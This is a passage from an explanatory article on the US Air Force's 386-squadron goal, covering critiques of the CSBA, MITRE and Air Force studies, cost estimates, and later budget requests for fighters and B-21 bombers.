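Harrison told Breaking Defense, in *F-35A, B-21 Buys Must Continue, But Where’s The $$, Says CSIS*, that CSBA's study "comes the closest" to what Congress had requested, because MITRE and the Air Force did not show enough of their work in public. He was harder on the Air Force, arguing that planners with unlimited money and no new technology arrive at a "trivial solution" of buying more of what they are already buying. CSBA avoided the worst of this problem by considering new aircraft and running a budget exercise, but it did not let the results of the exercise limit its recommendations.

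Harrison also criticized all three studies for not examining how to divide aircraft among active, reserve and National Guard units. He warned that a shortage of pilots and maintainers might limit growth more than anything else. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, helped fund his review, which favors wider use of drones. Cohn, who co-wrote the CSBA study, reviewed a draft.

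In a December 2019 paper for the Mitchell Institute, Gunzinger and Rehberg disputed the idea that the Air Force had a near-record budget, though they did not reply to Harrison directly. Of the roughly $205 billion that the service requested for fiscal 2020, about $39 billion would pass through to programs it does not control, mostly in intelligence. The remaining $166 billion was about 23 percent of the defense budget, a smaller share than the Army's or the Navy's.

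This is a fair correction to the total, but it barely affects Harrison's argument about operating costs. Less than $1 billion of the $39 billion was for operations and maintenance, for which the Air Force kept $64 billion. Harrison calculates that operations and maintenance cost 74 percent more per aircraft than in 2001, after adjusting for inflation.

At a Mitchell Institute panel on Capitol Hill in September 2019, Gunzinger said that a modernized force would cost less to sustain in the long run. He also warned that retiring aircraft before their replacements arrived would widen existing gaps, although all four of CSBA's teams had accepted that risk. He favored closing surplus bases to free up money but called it "not politically feasible". Defense Daily reported from the panel that both CSBA and MITRE saw a need for new fighters like the F-15EX, but only MITRE did.

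### The fate of the 386 squadrons

Estimates of the goal's cost varied widely. *Air Force 386 Squadron Plan*, a 2018 opinion article in Breaking Defense, estimated that it would require about $37 billion a year and up to 94,000 more personnel. Harrison's estimate was $13 billion, which covered only operating costs, and Wilson had mentioned 40,000 more airmen.

Even keeping the fleet at its current size would require the Air Force to spend far more on new aircraft than it had in recent decades. The CBO estimated that replacing existing aircraft one for one would cost an average of $15 billion a year in the 2020s and $23 billion a year in the 2030s, according to Harper in *Air Force Could Straggle to Grow Its Fleet*.

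The Air Force reaffirmed the goal in its fiscal 2020 budget but, as CSIS noted, took no steps toward it that year. The next year, CSIS's *U.S. Military Forces in FY 2021* described the service as backing away from the goal and planning to retire older aircraft and shrink. A lack of money was not the whole explanation, since the service's budget had grown significantly over four years without a matching increase in aircraft purchases, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Air Force* (2020).

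In December 2020, House and Senate negotiators directed the Air Force to build the 386 squadrons and raise its bomber fleet to 225, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. By 2025, however, the Air Force had fewer bombers than when the three studies came out.

The budget request for fiscal 2027 includes 62 new fighters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, short of the 72 a year that the Air Force has long considered necessary to keep its fleet from aging. Of these, 38 are F-35As, a little over half the yearly rate that CSBA recommended, and 24 are F-15EXs, matching the rate that MITRE proposed. Much of the new money would go to readiness instead. Spending on operations and maintenance for the active-duty force would rise by 21 percent, to $79.8 billion, and the Air Force would fund 93 percent of the upkeep that its weapons need, up from a historical level of about 85 percent.

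In May 2026 the Air Force's top planner said the service would probably decide in its fiscal 2028 budget request how many B-21s to buy beyond 100, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.
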